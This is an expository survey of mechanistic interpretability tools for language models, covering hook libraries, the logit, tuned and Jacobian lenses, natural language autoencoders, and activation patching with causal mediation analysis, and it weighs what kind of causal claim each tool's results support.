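# Tools for reading and changing the internals of language models, and what each can show about the causes of behaviour

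## What the tools read and change inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every piece of text that could come next. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules that determine these scores. Training sets billions of numerical parameters, and any rules the network follows are somewhere in those numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a network's internals to find out how it gets from input to output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the work back to attempts in the 1980s to label what single units in small networks had learned, but most current tools for language models date from after 2020.

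Researchers use these tools to support claims about causes, such as that a model answered "Paris" because it retrieved a stored fact, or that it refused a request because it classed the request as harmful. These claims vary in strength, and a tool's result often supports a weaker claim than its user has in mind. Knowing what can be read or changed inside a model helps in judging which claim a result supports.

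### One prompt from start to finish

*nnterp* (2025), a paper about a software library for interpretability experiments, uses the prompt "The capital of France is" as an example. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer handles this prompt as follows.

A tokenizer cuts the text into about five tokens, which are whole words or word fragments. The vocabulary usually has separate entries for "Paris" with and without a leading space, and a rarer name may begin with a fragment such as "Lyo". When nnterp reports the probability of an answer, it therefore tracks the first token of every such spelling.

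The model then looks up a vector for each token in its embedding matrix. That vector is the starting value, $h_0$, of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a feed-forward part called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

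Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ from every position $j$ up to and including $i$. A softmax over $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each vector, turns the comparisons into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to mix vectors from those positions and adds the result to position $i$. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a head's parameters into the query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices, which determine what it carries over. In the France prompt, the prediction comes from the last position, "is", so some head, or chain of heads, has to bring information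 there from "France". Otherwise the model could not tell this prompt from one about Italy.

The MLP works on each position separately. In its basic form it is a sum over neurons,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot h)\, v_j$$

in which neuron $j$ compares the residual stream with its own key vector $k_j$ (unrelated to the attention keys) and, where the match is good, adds its value vector $v_j$. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ sets how much. The formula resembles a lookup table, and this is why researchers who want to find stored facts so often start with the MLPs. Many newer models put an extra gate on each neuron.

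After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies the residual stream at "is" by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result, $u_t \cdot h_L$, is the logit of that token, its raw score, and a softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. Since $h_L$ is just the embedding plus everything the layers have added, the logit of "Paris" splits into a sum as well:

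$$u_{\text{Paris}} \cdot h_L = u_{\text{Paris}} \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} u_{\text{Paris}} \cdot \big(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big)$$

Many of the tools depend on this sum because it lets a researcher estimate how much one component contributed directly to one answer. The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real models apply before each component reads the stream. Barez and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that, for a fixed input, the step is close to a linear map with a single scaling factor. That factor varies between inputs, so contributions computed on two prompts are not strictly on the same scale.

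The tools read and change two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the trained parameters: the embedding and unembedding matrices, the attention matrices, and the keys and values of the MLP neurons. They are the same for every prompt. The activations are the vectors the model computes while processing a particular prompt, and they exist only for that run. Changing "France" to "Italy" in "The capital of France is" leaves the weights unchanged but changes the activations at "Italy" and "is". The activations at "The", "capital" and "of" stay the same because a mask stops each position from attending to later ones. Changing an activation affects only one run, whereas changing a weight affects every later run that uses it, including runs on prompts the researcher never looked at.

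### Features and superposition

Some neurons come close to representing a single concept, but many respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, a property called polysemanticity. In the residual stream, individual coordinates have no special status, because no operation there treats one axis differently from another. Researchers therefore look for features instead, which are directions in activation space, or units learned from activations, that respond to a recognisable property of the text.

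The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly perpendicular. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, each direction has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two, so an active feature alters the readings of the others. This interference does little harm if the three are rarely active together, and a space of several thousand dimensions has room for a very large number of directions with far smaller overlaps. Superposition is widely accepted but still unproven for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

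A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo this packing. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from that list, and training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the second term pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry then stands for a candidate feature with its own direction, and researchers label it by reading the texts on which it is most active. (A transcoder, a close relative, learns to imitate an MLP's output instead of rebuilding an activation.) The labels deserve some caution. In a poorly tuned autoencoder 10–50% of the entries may almost never activate, by the figures in Barez and colleagues, and others duplicate one another. There is also a more basic limit. The training objective rewards good reconstruction and sparsity,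 and nothing in it depends on what the language model goes on to do with the activation, which is why Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, class sparse autoencoders as correlational. Whether a feature affects behaviour is something a researcher has to test by changing it.

### How software reaches the internals

Most open models run in PyTorch, a programming framework that lets a user attach a function, called a hook, to any part of a network. Each time that part produces an output, PyTorch passes the output to the hook. The hook can save the output or return a replacement, which the rest of the network then uses.

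In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), for example, the experimenters attached hooks to components in every layer, ran the model on a clean prompt, stored the components' outputs and removed the hooks. They then ran the model on a corrupted prompt with a new hook that replaced a component's output with the stored version. This hook acted only while the model was processing the prompt. If it had stayed active during generation, it would have overwritten the activations for every new token with old ones and spoiled the rest of the answer. Such bugs can be mistaken for findings, and general-purpose libraries exist partly so that people don't have to write this code from scratch.

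The best-known tool is TransformerLens, which can cache any internal activation and edit, remove or replace it as the model runs. *reward-lens* (2026) calls it the field's "de-facto substrate", but it was built for networks that output scores over a vocabulary, so reward models, which give a whole response a single score, needed their own library. Until recently, TransformerLens reimplemented every architecture in its own code, so support for new models lagged and any difference from the original was a possible source of error. Version 3.0, announced on 17 April in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), wraps the model's native code from Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, and covers 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Old code still runs through a compatibility layer. Earlier versions folded the normalisation step into neighbouring weights and centred some of the matrices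 on loading. Version 3.0 leaves the weights unchanged by default, which matters to anyone repeating an old experiment, but users can still ask for the old processing.

NNsight, developed at Northeastern University, works on any PyTorch model and computes gradients with respect to intermediate values. Its package page lists release 0.8.4. It can send experiments to a remote service, the National Deep Inference Fabric. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues designed the service, described in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), so that people without large machines could share GPUs and preloaded models. The nnterp library is built on NNsight and gives the parts of different models uniform names. Another library, pyvene, is described in *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions* and is now at release 0.1.8. It works on any PyTorch architecture, and researchers use it to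 write interventions as small data structures that others can download and apply.

Model size is now less of a practical barrier to using these tools on open models. *vLLM-Lens* adds hooks to vLLM, an engine for running models at high speed. Its developers used four cluster nodes to run three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. This speed comes with less flexibility, since the tool reads and changes only the residual stream.

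All of these libraries need a running copy of the model that accepts hooks. When a company offers a model only through a text interface, the model runs on the company's own servers. Outsiders can vary the prompt and record the answers, which is behavioural testing, but they cannot save or overwrite activations or edit weights. The company's own staff can do all of this, and they sometimes publish part of what they find. *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models* (Nakauchi, 2026) lists web viewers for sparse-autoencoder features that OpenAI extracted from GPT-4 and Anthropic from Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders can use a viewer to browse features that somebody else chose to extract, but not to intervene on a prompt of their own.

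### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a researcher has full access to the model and wants to explain why it completes the France prompt with "Paris". The results below are invented to show what each kind of claim means.

A presence claim is a claim that information can be read from an activation. The researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, on middle-layer activations at "is" from many such prompts, and the probe predicts the right capital.

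A control claim is a claim that changing an internal quantity changes behaviour. For example, when a researcher adds a certain vector to the residual stream, the model answers "Rome".

A mediation claim holds that a component carries the effect of an input difference to the output. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", saves one MLP's output at "Italy", and puts it in place of the same MLP's output at "France" in the original run, a swap known as activation patching. Mueller and colleagues write the measured quantity, the indirect effect, as

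$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $x$ is the France prompt, $z$ is the MLP output with its normal value $z_1$ and its Italian value $z_2$, and $m$ could be the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". If $m$ is 6 in the normal run and −1 after the swap, the indirect effect is 7.

A mechanism claim holds that the model computes its answer by a stated algorithm. One possible algorithm is "move, then look up", in which attention carries the identity of the country from "France" to "is", and MLPs at "is" convert country to capital. A rival is "look up, then move", in which MLPs at "France" retrieve the capital and attention carries it to "is". The two predict different results for other inputs and other interventions, which is why a mechanism claim is useful. Mueller and colleagues define a mechanism strictly, as a causal chain from cause to effect, and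 equate an algorithm with a complete causal graph that explains how the model will generalise. They add that much of the mechanistic literature uses the word "mechanism" more loosely.

The probe's success does not show which algorithm the model uses. Even if the activation at "is" encoded only the country, the probe could learn from its training examples to match France with Paris, a step the model itself might not have performed at that point. Success on countries absent from the probe's training examples would make that explanation less plausible. Even then, later layers might not use the information about "Paris" that the probe reads from that activation.

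Control falls short for a different reason. Suppose we add $\alpha\, u_{\text{Rome}}$, a multiple of the unembedding vector for "Rome", just before the unembedding step. Setting normalisation aside, the logit of "Rome" rises by $\alpha \lVert u_{\text{Rome}} \rVert^2$ whatever the earlier layers did, even if the prompt has nothing to do with Rome. This shortcut is easy to recognise, but a vector added in the middle of the network can act through a similar one that is much harder to spot. A successful vector also doesn't rule out others. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only way the model represents refusal, or the whole of it.

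Mediation seems closer to showing a mechanism because the patched activation is one the model produced itself, but both algorithms may still predict the same result. The two prompts differ only at the word "France", so every difference between the runs starts at that position. Replacing the embedding there with the one for "Italy" makes the run identical to one in which "Italy" was typed. Replacing an MLP output a few layers later may change the answer because the MLP supplied the capital, or because it only strengthened a signal for the country that a later layer converts into the capital. The indirect effect measures how much of the change in the answer passes through the component, but not what the component computes or what happens elsewhere in the model. Barez and colleagues note that a finding that one MLP retrieves a fact about Paris may capture one real pathway among several.

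Researchers can combine the three, and usually should. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour, and the evidence for it typically comes from many mediation results. To get from a circuit to an algorithm, researchers also have to say what each part computes, then test predictions that differ from those of a rival account.

### Tool families and the access they need

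| Tool family | What it reads or changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses | Read an activation as scores over the vocabulary | Activations and the unembedding matrix |
| Probes | Read one chosen property from activations | Activations, plus labelled examples |
| Activation patching and ablation | Replace or remove activations during a run | Reading and writing activations |
| Attribution graphs | Read which features were active on one prompt and how they affected one output token | Activations, weights, and transcoders trained for that model |
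| Circuit extraction | Cuts or replaces connections between components to find the ones a behaviour needs | Reading and writing activations, often gradients too |
| Program compilation and recovery | Compilation writes a program into new weights; recovery looks for a program in a trained model | No existing model for compilation; weights and activations for recovery |
| Steering vectors | Add a direction to activations during generation | Writing activations, and usually reading them to find the direction |
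| Weight editing | Changes selected parameters permanently | Writing weights |

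## Reading what each token position encodes, layer by layer

The logit of "Paris" is a sum over layers, and a researcher can stop adding at any of them. Stopping at layer $\ell$ gives the score "Paris" would get if the later layers contributed nothing. The logit lens does this for every token in the vocabulary at once:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

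Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, whose rows are the vectors $u_t$, and norm is the model's final normalisation step. Both are already part of the model, so the method needs no training. At "is" in the France prompt, the method ranks the tokens at each layer, and a researcher can look for the first layer where "Paris" ranks highest.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that GPT-2's readings move fairly steadily towards the final answer with depth. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, however, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the top reading in more than half the layers was often just the input token at that position. They also found that the lens has a large bias. Averaged over many texts, it gives some tokens far more probability than the model's final output does, and in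 GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from the same family but of very different sizes, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

### Why early layers read badly

Training scores a model only on its final output, so an early layer need not store information in the form that the unembedding matrix reads. Suppose a network has a residual stream of two numbers, its later layers add the first number to the second, and the unembedding vector for "spider" is $(0, 1)$. An activation of $(2, 0)$ at layer $\ell$ then becomes $(2, 2)$ at the end, which gives "spider" a logit of 2. The logit lens, applied at layer $\ell$, gives it a logit of 0, because the first number has not yet been added to the second.

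Belrose and colleagues found that the pattern of variation among activations drifts from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the last one. A few coordinates with very high variance make this worse because they appear only at some layers. A simpler problem is that later layers may add much the same vector on every prompt, and the model can come to rely on that vector as a constant. The logit lens replaces everything the later layers add with zero, so it drops the constant too.

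A nonsensical reading at an early layer is weak evidence about what the layer contains, because the information may be missing or may be stored in another format.

### The tuned lens

The remedy that Belrose and colleagues propose is to learn a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ makes up for the missing constant, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the layer's format into the final one. To find them, the researchers freeze the model, start with a map that changes nothing, and minimise

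$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big]$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own output distribution and the KL divergence measures how far the lens's distribution is from it. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The resulting lenses had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better across the models tested. They also carried over to fine-tuned versions of a model: a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

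As with probes, a trained map may have learned a step that the model had not taken by that layer. Belrose and colleagues answer that the lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the correct answer, so training doesn't reward it for learning information the model lacks. That seems right for facts the model never learned, but the lens could still learn steps that the model takes only in later layers. The final output reflects the work of every layer, so training rewards a lens at layer 10 for predicting the results of layers 11 onwards, such as looking up the capital of France.

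Gurnee and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On prompts that need an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer. They found it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting such steps.

Belrose and colleagues ran a causal test in which they found the directions that most influenced the lens's output and removed them from the model's activations. These directions also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output, which is good evidence that the lens relies on features the model uses. But a lens that had learned to jump from "spider" to "8" would also pass this test, because the spider direction affects the output of a model that has yet to compute the number of legs.

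### Whose guess is it?

The same doubt applies to a more specific finding. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied tuned lenses to four open models and found that the top readings at early layers were mostly very common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top readings at the first layer but only about a third of the model's final predictions. Around 80% of those early readings had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as context comes in.

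The common words in early readings could instead come from the lens. If an activation contains no useful information, a tuned lens minimises its loss by outputting the model's average distribution, which ranks words like "the" highest. We would therefore expect common words in early readings even if the model had not yet formed any prediction.

Gupta and colleagues checked for bias of this kind in several ways. Each token's average probability under the tuned lens closely matched its average in the final output, whereas the logit lens badly underestimated common tokens in early layers. This shows only that the tuned lens doesn't inflate common words overall, since a lens that ignored the activation and always produced the average distribution would match perfectly. They also argue that a bias in the loss would affect every layer, while only early layers show the pattern. Again, both accounts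 predict this, because a lens relies less on averages once the activations carry more information.

Their retraining experiment is stronger evidence. They cut the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top reading in early layers of Pythia-6.9B, even though predicting it now did very little to reduce the loss. Lens training could still explain this result, because the map changes a whole activation and cannot adjust each token separately. Learning to favour other common words might therefore have raised the score of "the" as well.

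The best support for the lens comes from an experiment that doesn't use it. The researchers took the activation at the answer position from a sentiment question, where the options are "positive" and "negative", and put it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with a letter. In later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens's estimate of where this change happens is the first layer at which the valid options fill the top ranks. The estimate was close for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, so the lens at least partly tracks when these models narrow their output to a set of answers. It failed for Llama3-8B, where "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top readings. The experiment doesn't test whether the first layer "guesses" common words.

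For factual prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", Gupta and colleagues found that a one-token answer first became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, both of which have 32 layers. The first token of a longer answer became the top prediction at about layer 25. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first, second and third tokens appeared at around layers 27, 20 and 12. The later tokens are presumably easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the text. For example, "York" is likely after "New" even without knowing where the statue is. These results show the depth at which an affine map can recover the answer, but not that the model retrieved the fact there. One-token answers also did not consistently appear earlier for facts the model got wrong.

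### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues address the format problem by measuring how small changes to an activation affect the output and building a map from those measurements, rather than training a map to match the output. The method has four steps.

1. Take a prompt and choose a layer $\ell$ and a position $t$. A small nudge to the residual stream there passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at $t$ and at every later position $t'$.
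2. Compute the Jacobian $\partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$ by backpropagation. This is the matrix of derivatives that converts a small nudge at layer $\ell$ into the resulting shift at the end.
3. Average these matrices over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

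4. To read an activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

In the invented two-number network, the first number feeds into both final numbers and the second feeds only into itself, so

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

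and "spider" gets its proper score of 2. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens.

The averaging in step 3 matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with its particular use of the concept in that prompt. For example, in a question about legs, nudging the activation towards "spider" makes the model more likely to output "8". Hardly any of the 1,000 prompts ask about legs, so the average mostly keeps the link from the spider direction to the word "spider". Including later positions lets the lens also pick up words the model might produce after the next one.

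This method has two limitations. If a direction makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, the two effects cancel in the average. Derivatives describe the effects of small changes, so a lens built from them can misjudge what a large activation does.

### How to read the table

Applying the lens at every layer and position produces a table with one column per token and one row per layer. Each cell shows the top-ranked token for that activation. The top token is only a small part of the ranking, so the viewer that Gurnee and colleagues built also lets a user pick a token and see its rank in every cell. They renumber the layers from 0 to 100, so layer 50 is halfway through the network.

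One of their examples comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. They instructed it to evaluate 3² − 2 mentally while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and then read the column at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly":

| Depth | Top readings at "ook" |
|---|---|
| Early | "arithmetic", "math" |
| Later | "nine" |
| Later still | "seven", with "answer" and "equals" nearby |
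| Last few layers | the next fragment of the sentence, "edly" |

Down the column, the readings show the type of task, the intermediate value, the result, and then the text the model is about to produce. The copied sentence contains none of the arithmetic. Other columns follow a similar pattern. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readings are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they tend to show concepts that persist from one token to the next, and after that they show the upcoming token. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the early noise could mean either that those layers hold nothing of this kind or that the lens fails there.

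In a second arithmetic example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 to "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the last position, 21 reached the top rank first, at around layer 71. 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. A person would work through the values in the same order, but the table alone can't show that the model used them to reach its answer, because it would look the same if they were by-products of some other method. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran activation-patching experiments, which located the causally important steps at the same depths.

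### Concepts without a single token

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Its most obvious limit is that a concept that needs several tokens, such as "New York City", has no direction of its own and at best shows up as several related tokens. The logit lens and the tuned lens have the same limit. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions of the Jacobian lens for longer words and phrases.

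Some concepts may have no good word. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained a transformer whose units were designed to be easy to read. Most units in its feed-forward layers responded selectively to some recognisable input, but only about half had outputs that decoded to a category of words, even through a tuned lens. The units whose outputs did not decode this way were mainly abstract. This is one unusual model, so the proportion may not hold for ordinary ones.

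The lens also captures only a small part of what the residual stream holds. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from small sets of lens directions, typically about 25 at a time, these sets never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder avoids the one-token limit by describing an activation in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one built from two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

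One copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The activation goes into that prompt in place of the embedding of one special token, and the verbaliser then writes its explanation $z$ as normal text. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one from which the activation came. It reads the explanation without seeing the activation, and a learned affine map turns its last internal state into a guess $\hat h$. Training pushes $\hat h$ towards the original $h$:

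$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression, and the verbaliser with reinforcement learning because its text consists of discrete choices. The verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation and gets more reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its starting point.

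This objective doesn't reward text for being readable or true. The text is readable because both copies first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of text passages. Opus was prompted to list what a language model would have in mind where each passage stops. The paper acknowledges that this builds in unknown biases. In early runs that skipped this stage, the text sometimes became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

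Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ scores 0, and a perfect guess scores 1. With the summaries alone, the pair scored about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to be passing information in a private code.

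A reconstruction with a score of 0.7 could still miss a small but important part of the activation, because the score gives every unit of variance the same weight. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of an activation along their lens directions made up less than a tenth of the variance but had an outsized effect on what the model reported. A false statement in an explanation can also raise the score if it happens to lead the reconstructor to a vector close to the original.

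Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims about the input text from the verbaliser's explanations and judge each one. The explanations contained false claims "at a substantial rate", and that rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. General claims were more often true than specific ones. Given a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

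These checks work because the input text is available for comparison. The measured error rate doesn't cover claims about reasoning the model hasn't written out, because there is no text to check them against. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it can add information from its own training. Given an activation that encodes only "France" and "capital", it could infer "Paris" and write that. A tuned lens has the same problem when it outputs an answer that the layer doesn't yet encode, but the verbaliser can infer far more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could describe structure that isn't in the activation. They recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and then testing the resulting hypotheses by other means, as they do in safety audits.

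The method also takes a lot of compute. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, and training a pair for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 GPUs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions for several open models. They note that Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related design.

### Changing what the readout shows

So far, every result from a lens or a verbaliser supports only a presence claim. This includes results from the Jacobian lens. Its matrices come from causal effects, but those effects are averages over other prompts, and the researcher has not yet changed anything on the prompt being studied.

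Gurnee and colleagues make the change with a coordinate swap. Each token has a lens direction $v_t$ at each layer, the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. To exchange a source concept $s$ for a target $t$, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$, find the activation's coordinates along them, $c = V^{\dagger} h$, and set

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates. If an activation has 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edited one has 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Anything perpendicular to both directions stays as it was.

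The best-known example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" at every position changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step prompts, swapping in a random replacement from the same category made the appropriate new answer the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

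Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the swap was just inserting the new answer, which could happen if the "spider" direction partly encodes "8". They also swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two edits worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, at the median, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

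The France prompt gives a second reason to doubt the shortcut. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, replacing "France" with "China", in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the correct one for China. A direction that only made the model more likely to say "Beijing" could not have changed all three answers this way. Swaps were less reliable over a wider set of 192 such trials, succeeding in 76, or 101 when the strength of the edit was doubled. Swaps between countries worked best. Swaps between number words worked poorly, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because the lens directions for number tokens don't capture how the model encodes them.

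These results support the claim that swapping a direction can change the answer, but they leave open whether the model needs that direction when nobody intervenes. Removing directions tests this more directly. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active lens directions at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The heaviest version of this deletion brought accuracy on two-step prompts close to zero. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, barely moved, but scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. An edit to "France" can redirect the answer, but this does not show that all factual recall depends on these directions.

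Explanations from an autoencoder can be tested in a similar way. A researcher edits the explanation, runs both versions through the reconstructor, and adds the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", where the explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, and the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The edit could have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. They changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, without mentioning odd numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. That result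 is harder to explain as the edit making a particular word more likely, though the underlying behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

An experiment with short passages in various languages gives the clearest case of a correct reading that has no bearing on the answer. After a Spanish passage, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to name the language, to answer questions that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), to continue the text, or to say whether the language changed partway through. The Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" in all four cases. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. The model now named French as the language and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as the author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text.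 Across eight passages, the language name appeared in the readings about as often when the swap affected the answer as when it didn't. The model must be using some encoding of the language to continue in Spanish, but apparently not the one the lens picks up.

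## Measuring which components carry an effect: causal mediation and activation patching

Swapping lens directions can miss the encoding that a model uses. Activation patching doesn't require guessing the encoding, because it copies everything in an activation from one run into another, whatever the format.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe a browser tool that lets non-experts patch activations by dragging one cell of a table onto another. In their example, the model answers "Rome" to "The Colosseum is in the city of". When they copy the activation at "Tower" in layer 20 of a run about the Eiffel Tower into the same layer of the Colosseum run, the model answers "Paris". The logit lens ranks "France" first in that activation and "Paris" third. The patch shows that the activation is enough to change the answer, but not whether the change came from information about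 the city, the country or the identity of the tower.

Researchers usually repeat the swap for many layers, positions and components, and compare how much each swap changes the answer. These measures come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics older than language models.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. In 2001, Judea Pearl gave the definitions that interpretability researchers use, along with an example. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) retells it: a drug affects a disease but also gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease.

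The total effect is the difference in a patient's health with and without the drug. The direct effect is the change in the patient's health when we give the drug but hold aspirin at the amount they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the change when we withhold the drug but give the aspirin they would have taken on it. Nobody can observe the same patient in all of these conditions, so medical researchers estimate the effects under assumptions. Vig and colleagues point out that language models avoid this problem because a researcher can run a model on the same prompt under any combination of conditions.

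For a model, let $a$ be the original prompt and $b$ the changed one. Write $m(x, z_{x'})$ for the score of the output when the prompt is $x$ and the component $z$ has the value it takes on prompt $x'$. The three effects are

$$\mathrm{TE} = m(a, z_a) - m(b, z_b)$$
$$\mathrm{NDE} = m(a, z_a) - m(b, z_a)$$
$$\mathrm{NIE} = m(a, z_a) - m(a, z_b)$$

where N stands for "natural", Pearl's word for effects in which the mediator takes values that it would have had anyway. The order of subtraction matches the formula from Mueller and colleagues given earlier. Many papers subtract the other way round, which only flips the sign.

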